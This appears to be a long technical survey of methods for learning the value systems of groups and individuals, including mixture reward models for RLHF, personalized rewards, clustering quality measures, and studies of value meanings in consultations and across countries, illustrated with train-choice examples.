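| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 |
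| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 |

Most of the damage occurs by 2:1, when the minority is still a third of the users. When the minority's score is below 0.5, the model does worse than a coin toss for them, presumably because it has learned preferences that partly oppose theirs.

Chakraborty and colleagues replaced the single reward model with a mixture of reward models, which they fitted by expectation-maximization. They fixed the number of clusters in advance and assigned each user to only one. With 60 training users from two groups, the procedure had put every user in the right cluster after the fourth round. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues later adapted this procedure to value systems.

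A mixture still leaves open how one language model should behave towards both groups. Chakraborty and colleagues chose the behaviour $\pi$ that does best by the group it serves worst:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{u}\ F_u(\pi)\;-\;\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

$F_u(\pi)$ is the average reward according to group $u$'s model, and the last term penalises differences from the original language model. In practice, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward, trains the language model a little on that group's rewards, and repeats.

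On one pair of groups, the resulting model's responses beat the original Tulu2-7B's in 57.5% of comparisons by one group's standards and 60.0% by the other's. A model trained with a single reward on 10:1 data scored 55.1% and 45.1%. A fairer baseline is the single reward trained on 1:1 data, because the mixture had learned from an equal number of users in each group. That baseline scored 56.0% and 52.0%. Across the three pairs of groups tested, the second group's gain over it was 8, 2 and 3 percentage points. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains amount to one or two prompts. GPT-4 was also both the source of the preferences and the judge. The failure of the single reward model is therefore better established than the size of the improvement.

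### Mixtures and personal rewards since 2024

Later work has reduced the computation needed to apply the worst-off rule. *MPO* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) starts with language models that developers have already trained, each on one preference. It raises each model's output probabilities to a power and multiplies the results together. The paper proves that a suitable choice of powers solves a version of the max-min problem without further reinforcement learning. In a test with three aims (helpful, harmless and humorous), the lowest of the three win rates against the original model was 53.1%, compared with 46.1% for MaxMin-RLHF. Under a looser penalty for straying from the original model, the figures were 46.3% and 44.6%, so both methods did worse than the original model on at least one aim. The method needs somebody to label the preferences beforehand and does not discover groups.

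Finding the groups has proved harder than the perfect clustering in MaxMin-RLHF suggested. If 60% of anonymous answers favour the express over the regional train, we cannot tell whether 60% of travellers always prefer the express or every traveller prefers it 60% of the time. *MoPLEx* (2026) explores this problem for mixtures of Bradley-Terry models. In its tests on synthetic data, such mixtures did no better than random guessing with more than two groups. The method recovered the true clusters when each record ranked more than twice as many options as there were groups.

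A study of value systems can reduce the problem by recording who gave each answer. Several answers from one traveller show whether she is consistent, and together they provide some of the information that a longer ranking would. Removing identities to protect respondents loses this information and may make the groups impossible to find. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) examines whether personal rewards can still be inferred when nobody knows which annotator gave which answer.

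Other researchers have moved from groups to individuals. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) still defends clustering as a compromise, because a separate reward model for each user would be impractical. That is true if each model has to be trained from scratch, but most recent methods share nearly everything between users and estimate only a small personal part. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) lists several versions, including low-rank models, reward factorization and shared reward features. They all learn a few components of reward from everybody's data, then estimate how much each component counts for a particular person. This closely resembles applying value weights to a shared grounding, except that the components have no names such as "comfort".

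Even the personal part needs data. If a traveller prefers the express to the regional train with probability 0.73, her share of express choices over six comparisons has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Pooling six answers from each of a hundred similar travellers would reduce it to below 2 points. The data sets in common use lie at opposite extremes in data per person. As used in *One Adapts to Any* (2026), PRISM has 1,287 users with about six dialogues each, while Reddit TLDR has 40 users with about 3,750 labelled pairs each.

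*PerSPL* (2026) tries to make up for a user's short history by adding responses that nobody has labelled. The program predicts which of them each user would prefer, and trains on these predictions as well as the real answers. This can help if the first predictions are good, but it adds no new evidence about the user.

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from artificial users. Two of the three benchmarks in *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) construct users' preferences from dimensions of response quality, and the third simulates users by combining existing reward models. Users built this way fit the assumption that preferences are made of a few shared ingredients almost by design. Real people may be less consistent and may care about things that no ingredient covers.

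### Comparing the forms

| | One aggregate | A model for each person | A set of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data needed per person | Few answers if the model pools them; many if it combines individual value systems | Many, or few with help from other people's data | Enough to tell which group fits |
| Newcomers | Receive the same treatment as everyone | Must answer questions or build up a history | Join a group after a few answers |
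| Legibility | One set of weights, which may describe nobody | Readable one at a time, but not as a picture of society | A few sets of weights, with the size of each group |
| Small groups | Ignored at $p=1$; can dominate at $p=\infty$ | Protected if their members supply enough data | Protected only if they get a group of their own |

Groups have their clearest advantage with newcomers. The hurried travellers choose the express over the regional train with probability 0.73, and the thrifty travellers do so with probability 0.20. If the groups are the same size and a newcomer chooses the express three times out of three, the odds are about 50 to 1 that she belongs with the hurried. Three choices would be far too few to estimate her weights from scratch.

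But the calculation assumes that she belongs to one of the two groups. A traveller might instead have weights of 0.1 for time, 0.1 for cost and 0.8 for comfort. She usually prefers the regional train to the express, so the program would classify her as thrifty and recommend the regional train, although she wants the direct train. Asking her to compare the regional and direct trains would help reveal the mistake. It is therefore worth choosing questions that can show that a newcomer fits no group, as well as which group fits best.

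*Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) describes an intermediate approach. Its program models a new user as a blend of earlier users who made similar choices, and picks each question by how much the answer is expected to reveal about which of them she resembles. This approach doesn't require fixing the number of groups, and it can represent someone who falls between two groups. However, it doesn't give a ministry a short list of value systems to read.

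Personal models also need to recognise returning users. According to *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), they generally rely on persistent user identifiers or logs of past interactions. Someone who doesn't want a travel company to keep such a record might prefer to answer three questions and have the company use a group's weights.

Legibility depends on the kind of model as well as the number of models, since a traveller can object to a weight of 0.2 on comfort but not to the unnamed numbers in a neural network. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) aims for personal reward models that people can interpret, and describes several ways to use them. Developers can train a separate system for each user, or keep one shared system that generates several candidates and use each user's reward model to choose among them. The second option suits a route planner because it already has a list of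 routes to rank.

It is easy to overstate how well a personal model protects small groups. A method that fills gaps in a person's data from other users will draw mostly on the majority, so an unusual person with a short history may be treated much as they would be under a single aggregate. Clustering has a similar weakness, because a program limited to three groups will put a 2% minority wherever that reduces the overall fit least.

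### Joint decisions with several groups

Even with a set of groups, the rail company still needs a rule for choosing which train to run, and reasonable rules lead to different choices. The table uses the total scores of the hurried and thrifty travellers for the three trains.

| Train | Hurried | Thrifty | Average, groups of equal size | Average, 80% hurried | Lower of the two scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
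| Express | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1.40 | 1.76 | 0.8 |
| Direct | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.4 |
| Regional | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.0 |

If the groups are the same size, the regional train has the best average. If 80% of travellers are hurried, the express has the best average and would also win a majority vote. The direct train wins under the worst-off rule whatever the group sizes, although it is neither group's first choice. Separating the groups shows the conflict, but somebody still has to decide how much a large group's gain should count against a small group's loss.

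The worst-off rule also requires scores that are comparable between groups. If the thrifty group's scores were twice as large (1.6, 2.8 and 4.4), their ranking of the trains would be the same, but the rule would now pick the express. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward will determine the result if it is always lower than the others, and they put all the rewards on a common scale before combining them. For value systems, a shared grounding with weights that sum to 1 partly provides a common scale, but it doesn't establish that a score of 1.4 represents the same satisfaction for a hurried traveller as for a thrifty one.

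The two rules also respond differently to errors in the clustering. If a program wrongly splits one group into two halves with the same weights, an average by size doesn't change. The worst-off rule counts every group equally, whatever its size, so a handful of people grouped by mistake can decide the outcome. It is therefore important to check that the smallest groups are real before using this rule.

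Sometimes policymakers can make a different decision for each group. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that a council could offer different energy policies in different districts if members of the same group tend to live near one another. They also suggest using the groups to target marketing and electoral campaigns, but people who took part in a consultation on energy policy may not have agreed to such a different use of their data.

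## Stating what makes a set of group value systems good

An algorithm can sort the same people into groups in many ways, so it needs a score to compare the groupings. The score determines what kind of groups a study reports, so anyone judging the study needs to know what makes a grouping score well.

### The formal definition

Let $J$ be the people in a society, $E$ the entities they compare, and $V=\{v_1,\dots,v_m\}$ the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues write the value system of a society as a triple $(\beta,\Omega,\preccurlyeq_V)$:

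- $\preccurlyeq_V$ is the shared grounding.
- $\Omega$ is the set of $L$ group value systems, written $\preccurlyeq^l$.
- $\beta$ is the function that assigns every person to exactly one of them.

The definition specifies only the form of an answer. If a program put every hurried traveller in the thrifty group, its output would be useless but would still count as "a value system of the society". Four further measures, all based on counting disagreements, are needed to tell good answers from bad ones.

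### Four measures

**Discordance** is the share of compared pairs on which two orderings disagree. For a set of pairs $D$,

$$d_D(\preccurlyeq^1,\preccurlyeq^2)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(e,e')\in D}\mathbb{1}\left[\preccurlyeq^1\text{ and }\preccurlyeq^2\text{ differ on }(e,e')\right]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise. The grounding ranks the three trains from most to least comfortable as direct, regional, express. A traveller who finds the express more comfortable than the regional train, but agrees on the other two pairs, has a discordance of 1/3 with the grounding.

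Implementations need to handle ties carefully. The 2025 version treats indifference as a third answer, so a tie always disagrees with a strict preference. The 2026 formula checks only whether both orderings place the second entity at least as high as the first. Read literally, it makes a tie conflict with a strict preference for the first entity but not with a strict preference for the second. Reversing the order of a pair can therefore change the count.

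**Coherence** measures how well the grounding fits people's judgements about each value:

$$\mathrm{CHR}=1-\frac{1}{m\,|J|}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j\in J}d_{D_j}(\preccurlyeq_i,\preccurlyeq_i^j)$$

Here $D_j$ contains the pairs that person $j$ compared, $\preccurlyeq_i$ is the grounding's ordering on value $v_i$, and $\preccurlyeq_i^j$ is the person's own ordering on it. A coherence of 1 means that the grounding matches every answer people gave about what promotes each value. Because the formula averages over values, a coherence of 0.9 across three values can mean 0.9 on each, or 1 on time and cost and 0.7 on comfort. Studies should therefore report the figure for each value.

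**Representativeness** applies the same idea to people's overall choices:

$$\mathrm{REPR}=1-\frac{1}{|J|}\sum_{j\in J}d_{D_j}(\preccurlyeq^{\beta(j)},\preccurlyeq^{j})$$

Representativeness is the share of a person's choices that their group's value system predicts correctly, averaged over people, so someone who answered five questions counts as much as someone who answered five hundred. The average can hide a minority whose choices are predicted poorly. Representativeness is 0.95 if the value systems correctly predict 95% of each person's choices, but also if they predict every choice correctly for 95% of people and none for the other 5%.

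Even the correct value systems may have a representativeness well below 1. If the hurried traveller answers according to the Bradley-Terry model, she prefers the express to the regional train with probability 0.73, the express to the direct train with probability 0.65, and the direct to the regional train with probability 0.60. Over many repetitions of the three questions, her true ordering would match only 66% of her answers. A representativeness close to 1 can therefore mean that people choose very consistently, or that the program has fitted random variation in their choices.

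**Conciseness** is the discordance between the two most similar group value systems:

$$\mathrm{CONC}=\min_{l\neq l'}\ d_D(\preccurlyeq^{l},\preccurlyeq^{l'})$$

$D$ now contains the pairs that anybody in the society compared, and the 2025 version again gives each person equal weight. The name "conciseness" is a little misleading because the measure doesn't count groups. A high value means every group differs clearly from every other, and a value of 0 means at least two groups answer all the questions identically. Adding another value system can never raise the minimum, so conciseness tends to be higher with fewer groups.

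Conciseness also depends on which questions are asked. The hurried and thrifty travellers rank the three trains in opposite orders, so conciseness is 1 over those three pairs. If we add a fourth pair in which one train is faster, cheaper and more comfortable than the other, both groups choose the same train and conciseness drops to 0.75, although neither group has changed. With three or more groups, conciseness cannot exceed two thirds, ignoring ties, because at least two of any three groups must agree on a question with two answers. For three groups, 0.43 therefore indicates more separation than it seems to.

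### The two-level problem

In 2025, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues combined the measures in one optimization problem:

$$\max_{W,L,\beta}\ \frac{\mathrm{CONC}}{1-\mathrm{REPR}}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad G_V\in\arg\max_{G}\ \mathrm{CHR}(G)$$

$W$ contains the groups' weights and $G_V$ the alignment functions. The condition on the right restricts the search to groundings with the highest achievable coherence. Within that restriction, the program maximizes the ratio over the weights, the number of groups and the assignment.

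The restriction stops the program from improving its predictions by learning false meanings for the values. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fitted one unrestricted model to the choices of 388 Swiss train travellers, and it reached a representativeness of 0.964. However, coherence was around 0.5 or lower for every value, so what the model had learned under the label "time" bore little relation to how quick a train is.

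Taken literally, the restriction means that a grounding with a coherence of 0.951 beats one with 0.950 even if it lowers representativeness from 0.9 to 0.7. This matters little when everyone's judgements about the values agree, because many groundings then reach a coherence of 1. But when people in a society understand the values slightly differently, a few answers about comfort can determine which groundings the program may use.

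### Adapting the Dunn index

The ratio adapts the Dunn index, which J. C. Dunn published in 1974 to judge clusters of data points. mlr-org, which maintains machine learning software, defines the original index as the smallest distance between two clusters divided by the largest cluster diameter. Both involve distances between individual members.

Distances between members can't be used here because two people may never have compared the same pair of options. In the Swiss data, each traveller saw different trips, so the discordance between two travellers cannot be calculated. But a group's value system can predict an answer to any question, including every question a particular person was asked. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore use only distances between a person and a value system or between two value systems.

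The adapted index also replaces the largest diameter with an average. A single badly represented person therefore barely changes the score, whereas one member far from the rest of a cluster worsens the original index. This makes the score less sensitive to careless answers, but also to people whose priorities the groups don't represent well.

The 2026 paper starts from a different index, which Sid Ray and Rose Turi devised for choosing the number of clusters in an image. With the measures above, it becomes $(1-\mathrm{REPR})/\mathrm{CONC}$, and lower is better. This is simply the 2025 ratio upside down, so on its own it would select the same groups. The real change is a 1 added to the denominator:

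$$\Gamma=\frac{1-\mathrm{REPR}}{1+\mathrm{CONC}}$$

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, conciseness is likely to reach 0 during the search, which would mean dividing by 0 in the Ray-Turi ratio. Second, they wanted representativeness to take priority. The new denominator ranges only from 1 to 2, so moving from identical groups to completely opposed ones can at most halve the score, which is the same effect as raising representativeness from 0.90 to 0.95. Under the 2025 ratio, raising conciseness from 0.1 to 0.2 was enough to have that effect.

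The choice of formula can change which result looks better. In the 2026 paper's simulated firefighting task, which has five true value systems, the 2025 algorithm averaged 0.915 for representativeness and 0.163 for conciseness, while the newer algorithm averaged 0.968 and 0.049. Calculated from these averages, the 2025 ratio is higher, and so better, for the older algorithm (1.9 against 1.5). The 2026 score is lower, and so better, for the newer one (0.03 against 0.07). The 2026 score gives the more sensible ranking here, because the older algorithm found too few groups and the newer one found four or five. The paper's results label the 2026 score "Ray-Turi", but the added 1 means it isn't comparable with Ray-Turi values from other studies.

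### Four people and five pairs

A small example shows how the two scores behave. Four people compare the same five pairs of options. Writing 1 when a person prefers the first option and 0 when they prefer the second, their answers are:

- Ana: 11111
- Ben: 11110
- Cleo: 00111
- Dan: 00110

If everybody is in one group with the prediction 11111, it gets none of Ana's answers wrong, one of Ben's, two of Cleo's and three of Dan's. The discordances are 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, with an average of 0.3, so representativeness is 0.7. No other single set of predictions does better. The table compares this with some larger sets of groups.

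| Predictions | Representativeness | Conciseness | 2025 ratio (higher is better) | 2026 score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11111 for all | 0.70 | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 11111 for Ana and Ben, 00111 for Cleo and Dan | 0.90 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.071 |
| 11111 for Ana and Ben, 00110 for Cleo and Dan | 0.90 | 0.6 | 6 | 0.063 |
| 11111 for Ana, 11110 for Ben, 00111 for Cleo and Dan | 0.95 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.042 |
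| Each person's own answers | 1.00 | 0.2 | infinite | 0 |

With four groups, the 2025 ratio divides 0.2 by 0 and is infinite, while the 2026 score is 0, the best possible value. Neither formula limits the number of groups once a perfect fit is available. Conciseness no longer affects the 2026 score, because 0 divided by anything between 1 and 2 is still 0. Two people with identical answers could then be put in separate groups without making that score worse. Ben's last answer might also be a slip, in which case he and Ana have the same value system and the perfect fit separates them because of a mistake. In practice, the analyst has to set a maximum number of groups.

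Neither score can show whether a society needs groups at all. Conciseness is a comparison between two groups, so it is undefined when there is only one. Only representativeness can be used to compare one group with two. Here it is 0.7 with one group and 0.9 with two, but adding a second group will hardly ever make it worse.

In the two-group rows, Cleo and Dan disagree about the last pair, so representativeness is the same whether the prediction for their group is 1 or 0. But predicting 0 sets the group further apart from Ana and Ben's, and raises the ratio from 4 to 6. The score is therefore higher for the more polarized description of the same four people. It may even be higher when the prediction goes against a narrow majority of a group's own members. Starting from a ratio of 4 in this example, an extra 0.2 of conciseness raises the score if representativeness falls by less than 0.05.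 The 2026 score has the same tendency, but there the fall must be less than about 0.014. A reader who sees two sharply opposed groups should check how evenly the members of each were split on the questions that separate them.

### Two groundings with the same orderings

The example took for granted that some set of weights produces each pattern of answers. Whether one does depends on the alignment scores as well as on the orderings behind them. The 2025 supplement proves this with three unnamed entities, which can stand for the three trains. Consider only time and cost. On time, the order is express, direct, regional, and on cost it is the reverse. Two sets of scores match these orderings:

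| Train | First grounding (time, cost) | Second grounding (time, cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Express | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direct | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.7) |
| Regional | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

Both groundings have a coherence of 1. Suppose a traveller likes the express best, the regional train second and the direct train least. With the first grounding, weights of 0.6 for time and 0.4 for cost give the express a total of 0.6, the regional train 0.4 and the direct train 0.3, which matches the traveller's ranking.

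With the second grounding, the direct train cannot come last under any weights. The express scores $w_{time}$, the regional train scores $w_{cost}$, and the direct train scores $0.3\,w_{time}+0.7\,w_{cost}$. The direct train's score is a weighted average of the other two, so it always lies between them.

A program that learned the meanings of the values before learning the weights might choose the second grounding, because judgements about time and cost alone do not distinguish it from the first. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues therefore learn meanings and weights together, using people's choices to pick among groundings that fit the value judgements equally well.

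They found the same effect in the Swiss data. With a single group, learning everything together gave a representativeness of 0.807, while fixing the grounding first gave 0.750, even with far more training steps. Coherence was 1 in both cases. Part of the gain may have come from a gap in the data. In 28% of the comparisons, one route had fewer changes and the other a shorter interval between trains, and the researchers did not specify which was more comfortable. The jointly learned value system put almost all its weight on comfort, possibly because these routes could be ranked on comfort to fit people's choices. Joint learning can thus improve the predictions by including other considerations in a value that the data don't fully define.

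The example also shows how loosely choices can determine weights. With the first grounding, any time weight between 0.5 and 0.7 ranks the trains as the traveller does, so a reported weight of 0.6 would be more precise than the evidence supports.

Joint learning cannot always find a grounding that suits everyone. Suppose a second traveller agrees about time and cost but likes the direct train best, while the first ranks it last. With the other scores as in the table, whatever the weights, the direct train can come first only if its two scores add up to more than 1, and last only if they add up to less than 1. No shared grounding can meet both conditions. Rescaling the scores or adding groups doesn't help, but adding comfort as a third value does, because the direct train is the most comfortable and the second traveller may care about that. When more groups fail to improve representativeness,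 a missing value is one possible explanation.

### What linear weights leave out

Readable weights require the assumption that a gain on one value can always make up for a loss on another. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge in their paper on individuals that this assumption is strict. It excludes at least three familiar ways of choosing.

**Thresholds.** One traveller may be indifferent to fares up to €30 but refuse to pay more. A learned alignment function can drop steeply at €30, but everyone shares that function, and each person's weight scales the whole function. Suppose a second traveller cares moderately about every euro. To represent the first traveller's indifference between €10 and €20, the model must give her a lower weight on cost, relative to time, than it gives the second. The drop at €30 then deters the second traveller even more than the first. A route planner can avoid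 this problem by removing trains over a person's limit before it ranks the rest.

**Absolute priorities.** Some people want the fastest train whatever it costs and look at the fare only to break ties. Other models of values can represent this strict ordering directly. Weights can produce the same choices when there are few options. If journey times differ by at least one minute and fares by at most €100, it is enough for the weight on each minute to be more than a hundred times the weight on each euro. If times can differ by one second, the ratio has to exceed 6,000, and if the differences can be arbitrarily small, no ratio is large enough. A group with nearly all its weight on time may therefore consist of people who would never trade time for money, or of people who would do so only for a larger saving per minute than the study offered.

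**Dependence on context.** Suppose a traveller chooses a cheap basic seat over an expensive comfortable one on a short journey, but chooses the comfortable seat on a long one. If the seats' scores for cost and comfort are the same on both journeys, no single set of weights can reproduce her choices. The two seats on each journey take equally long, so time adds the same amount to both totals and cancels out. That leaves the same comparison between cost and comfort, so the result must be the same on both journeys.

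The occasion can also change a person's whole ordering. If somebody is hurried on weekdays and thrifty at weekends, and answers equally often on both, half of her answers will contradict the value system of whichever group she is in. The definition makes this unavoidable because $\beta$ assigns her permanently to one group. One remedy would be to assign each combination of person and occasion to a group, but this would require recording the occasion and collecting more answers from everyone. *An Architecture for Learning Context-based Value Systems* (Holgado-Sánchez, Ossowski and Billhardt, 2025) outlines a way to represent value systems that vary with context and to learn them from examples.

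The Swiss data give a rough idea of how much worse a weighted sum may fit people's choices than an unrestricted model. A single unrestricted model for all 388 travellers reached 0.964, compared with 0.807 for a single set of weights. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighting of simple values. Some of the difference could come from memorization, since a network of the size they describe has roughly 2,700 adjustable parameters and the data contain only 3,492 choices. But if most of the difference remains on new choices, much of the weighted sum's misfit comes from its linear form rather than from differences between people. Some of the groups that a clustering method finds could then be compensating for nonlinear preferences that a weighted sum can't represent.

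## Learning what each value means and testing whether the meaning is shared

A group's weight on comfort shows how much the group prioritises comfort only if the program has learned what the group's members mean by comfort. Choices alone do not reveal this, so a study also needs judgements about which trains are quicker, cheaper or more comfortable. The choices and the judgements can cover different pairs of trains, and different people can answer about different trains.

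### Why choices are not enough

Only judgements about time and cost can show which label belongs to which column. If a study recorded only choices, we could swap the time and cost columns in the three-train example, along with each traveller's weights on them. Every total and prediction would stay the same, but we would mislabel the hurried travellers as thrifty.

Those judgements still leave room for a less obvious mistake. Suppose the program learns these scores instead of the original ones:

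| Train | Time | Cost | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 2.0 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Direct | 1.4 | 1.4 | 3 |
| Regional | 1.0 | 2.2 | 2 |

Each column ranks the trains as before, so the new scores match every judgement about the values. If the hurried traveller puts all her weight on time, her totals are 2.0, 1.4 and 1.0, the same as in the original model. The thrifty traveller's totals are also unchanged if he puts all his weight on cost. But these weights leave out comfort, which both travellers weighted at 0.2 in the original model. The program has mixed some comfort into the scores for time and cost.

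The right kind of additional data can reveal the mixture. We can ask people to compare two trains that take equally long and cost the same but differ in comfort. People will call them equal on time, but the mixed scores rank the more comfortable one as faster. We can also ask how large the differences are. On the original time scores, the express's lead over the direct train is twice the direct train's lead over the regional, but on the mixed scores it is only one and a half times that lead.

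### Sources of judgements about values

The most direct source is the people in the study. In their paper on individuals, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest capturing how strong people's judgements are by having them rate each option and converting the ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. Comfort ratings of 4 and 2 on a five-point scale give a strength of 0.88. On a ten-point scale, the same opinion might come out as 8 and 4, which gives 0.98. The length of the scale affects the result, so everyone needs to use the same one.

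Learning what a value means can take very few judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a value depends linearly on $p$ measured features, exact comparisons among $p+1$ well-chosen options are enough to recover it. For trains described by journey time, fare, number of changes and the interval between trains, that would be five trains. A real study needs many more comparisons, because nobody knows beforehand whether the value is linear and people cannot say exactly how much better one option serves the value than another.

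They also suggest combining different people's answers into one consensus strength. This is risky for a study testing whether a meaning is shared, because the combined label can hide disagreement. If seven travellers in ten find the direct train more comfortable, the label could be 0.7, which is also what a single traveller with a mild preference would produce.

Experts can instead write a rule, such as "the train with the shorter journey is better in terms of time". This takes little effort and gives consistent labels, but it doesn't test anyone's understanding. In the Swiss study, the value labels came from a rule based on each route's features. The coherence of 1 therefore shows that the program learned the rule, not that the travellers agreed with it.

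Users can also supply the meaning, as the doctors in Barcelona do for four principles of medical ethics: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Rodríguez-Soto and colleagues (2025) designed a user study for this purpose, which Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues regard as a form of value learning from highly structured demonstrations. The choice of participants matters because agreement among doctors about what respects autonomy would not show that their patients agree.

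A third source is behaviour that serves a single value. Suppose we ask someone to travel as comfortably as possible, and she always takes the direct train rather than the express or the regional train. We learn that the direct train is the most comfortable, but not which of the other two is more comfortable. We need to know that too, because a group's value system has to rank all three.

### Meanings from comparisons, weights from behaviour

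For this reason, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues learn meanings from comparisons and use behaviour only for the weights. Their entities are courses of action made up of many steps, such as a drive through a city. Each step has a score for each value, and the scores add up over the whole course. The method has two stages:

1. For each value, a neural network learns the scores of single steps from comparisons of whole courses of action, including how strongly one beats the other.
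2. With those scores fixed, the program guesses an agent's weights, works out how somebody with those weights would behave, and counts how often each action would occur in each situation. It compares these counts with the agent's actual behaviour and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

The second stage is a form of **inverse reinforcement learning**, which infers what an agent is trying to achieve from what it does.

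The researchers tested the method on two simulations. In the first, a firefighter in a burning high-rise balances professionalism (good firefighting practice) against proximity (saving lives above all else). Evacuating people scores well on proximity, but can score badly on professionalism if the fire is intense and the firefighter knows little about the building. The scores are hard to learn because they depend on the situation, but after training on 10,000 comparisons, the program used the meanings it had learned to order about 99% of test pairs correctly. It then recovered the weights that six simulated firefighters gave the two values to within 0.002.

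The second simulation uses part of Shanghai's road network, with 714 road segments and three values: sustainability (low fuel use), comfort and efficiency (short travel time). The meanings of these values were simple, and the program learned them almost perfectly from 7,000 comparisons. It also reproduced the routes of all ten simulated drivers, but it found the wrong weights for some of them, as these four cases show.

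| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 99.8% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |

The driver in the last row doesn't care about sustainability, yet the program gives sustainability a weight of 0.15. Cars in this network use less fuel on faster roads, so quick routes tend to be economical too, and weight can shift from one value to the other without changing the best route. Having an exact definition of each value did not prevent this error.

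The learned weights produce the driver's routes but, as the last column shows, put 5% of randomly chosen pairs of routes in the wrong order, because the demonstrations include only routes that are best for the driver. Asking drivers to compare routes they would never take could narrow down the weights. The most useful comparisons would be between a fast route that burns a lot of fuel and a slow one that burns little.

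Both tests were also easier than any real study would be. The comparisons included the exact strength of each preference and contained no mistakes. The program calculated how often each action occurred from the agents' true decision rules rather than estimating it from a sample of trips. The firefighter result shows that the method can work when people behave as the model assumes. The road result is more informative for someone planning a study, because the learned weights were wrong even under these conditions.

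### Conflicts between choices and stated reasons

People's explanations also give evidence of what values mean to them. In the energy consultation in Súdwest-Fryslân, 876 of the 1,376 participants gave 3,229 reasons for supporting particular policies. Four annotators had marked the values mentioned in each reason. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) compared the value rankings implied by the choices with those implied by the reasons, using the five most common values: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination.

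A table of links between values and policies represented what each value meant. A value was relevant to a policy if at least 20 of the reasons for that policy mentioned it. Every participant started with the same table as a shared grounding for the values. To rank a person's values from choices alone, the program scored each value by adding up the points the person had assigned to the policies linked to it.

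A serious flaw in this procedure was that it ranked cost-effectiveness first, or joint first, for every participant, whatever they chose. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six policies, so it always received the full 100 points. Choices cannot show how much people care about a value if the grounding gives every option the same score on it.

Liscio and colleagues then let residents' stated reasons override the shared table. Suppose a resident gives 60 points to having the municipality take the lead and 40 to energy storage. All five values are relevant to the first policy, but leadership and cooperation are not relevant to storage. Based on her choices alone, leadership and cooperation get 60 points each and the other three values get 100 each. But the only reason she gives is that the municipality should provide leadership.

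For this resident, the program removes the links between the first policy and the three values it had ranked above leadership, which drops those values to 40 points. Leadership and cooperation now tie at the top, and the program ranks leadership first because she mentioned it. She ends up with a small personal grounding, which can differ from everyone else's.

To test the rankings, two evaluators read participants' choices and reasons and judged which of two values mattered more to each person. Where the evaluators agreed, a method that used both choices and reasons matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as one that used choices alone. A method that used only reasons did nearly as well as the combination.

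That ratio probably overstates the usual benefit. The researchers chose pairs of values that their methods ranked differently, and the choice-based method was at a disadvantage because it always ranked cost-effectiveness first. The evaluators answered "I do not know" in 281 of 1,047 comparisons, and when two evaluators both gave a judgement on the same comparison, they agreed in only 122 of 269 cases, or 45%. If two informed readers often disagree about a person's values, agreement with them is weak evidence that a method is accurate. Asking the participants themselves would have been better, as Liscio and colleagues acknowledge.

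Scholars also disagree about whether stated reasons should take priority over choices. The study follows the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argued that valuing something involves treating it as a reason when deliberating. On that view, a value that guided a choice should appear in the person's explanation. Psychologists such as Jonathan Haidt hold that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions, in which case people may construct the explanation afterwards. Bourdieu's account of habitus also favours choices over stated reasons. The case for prioritising reasons is stronger in a public consultation, where people are supposed to deliberate, than for quick choices on a station platform.

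A person's choices can conflict with her reasons because the program misread her text, because she acts against her stated values, or because she connects the policy with different values than the table lists. Only the last is a difference in meaning, so somebody has to ask her which explanation applies. To save effort, Liscio and colleagues tried starting with the people whose two rankings were furthest apart. They simulated this by revealing the existing annotations a few participants at a time. The language model that learned to recognise values in text improved no faster than when they picked people at random, and the resulting value rankings were not clearly better.

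This is probably because the strategy tended to choose people who had written few reasons. Rankings based on so little text consist mostly of ties, which puts them far from the rankings based on choices. The program therefore often picked people who had written little, even if their answers didn't conflict. A study that uses this kind of check should separate people who gave conflicting answers from those who gave hardly any.

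### Meanings across countries

Psychologists have compared what people in different countries have in mind when they think of a value. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value mattered, who was involved and what those people did. The study covered 23 of Schwartz's values, with four assigned to each participant.

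The examples differed between countries in several meaningful ways, but they also varied a great deal within each country. A second study reversed the task by giving 677 participants examples and asking which value each belonged to. Participants could match the examples to the right values even when only people from another country had produced those examples.

Hanel and colleagues conclude that people can share the abstract meaning of a value but think of different behaviour first. In their example, protecting the environment may bring saving water to mind sooner where water is scarce, and recycling sooner where there are facilities for it, although people in both places can recognise that both behaviours protect the environment.

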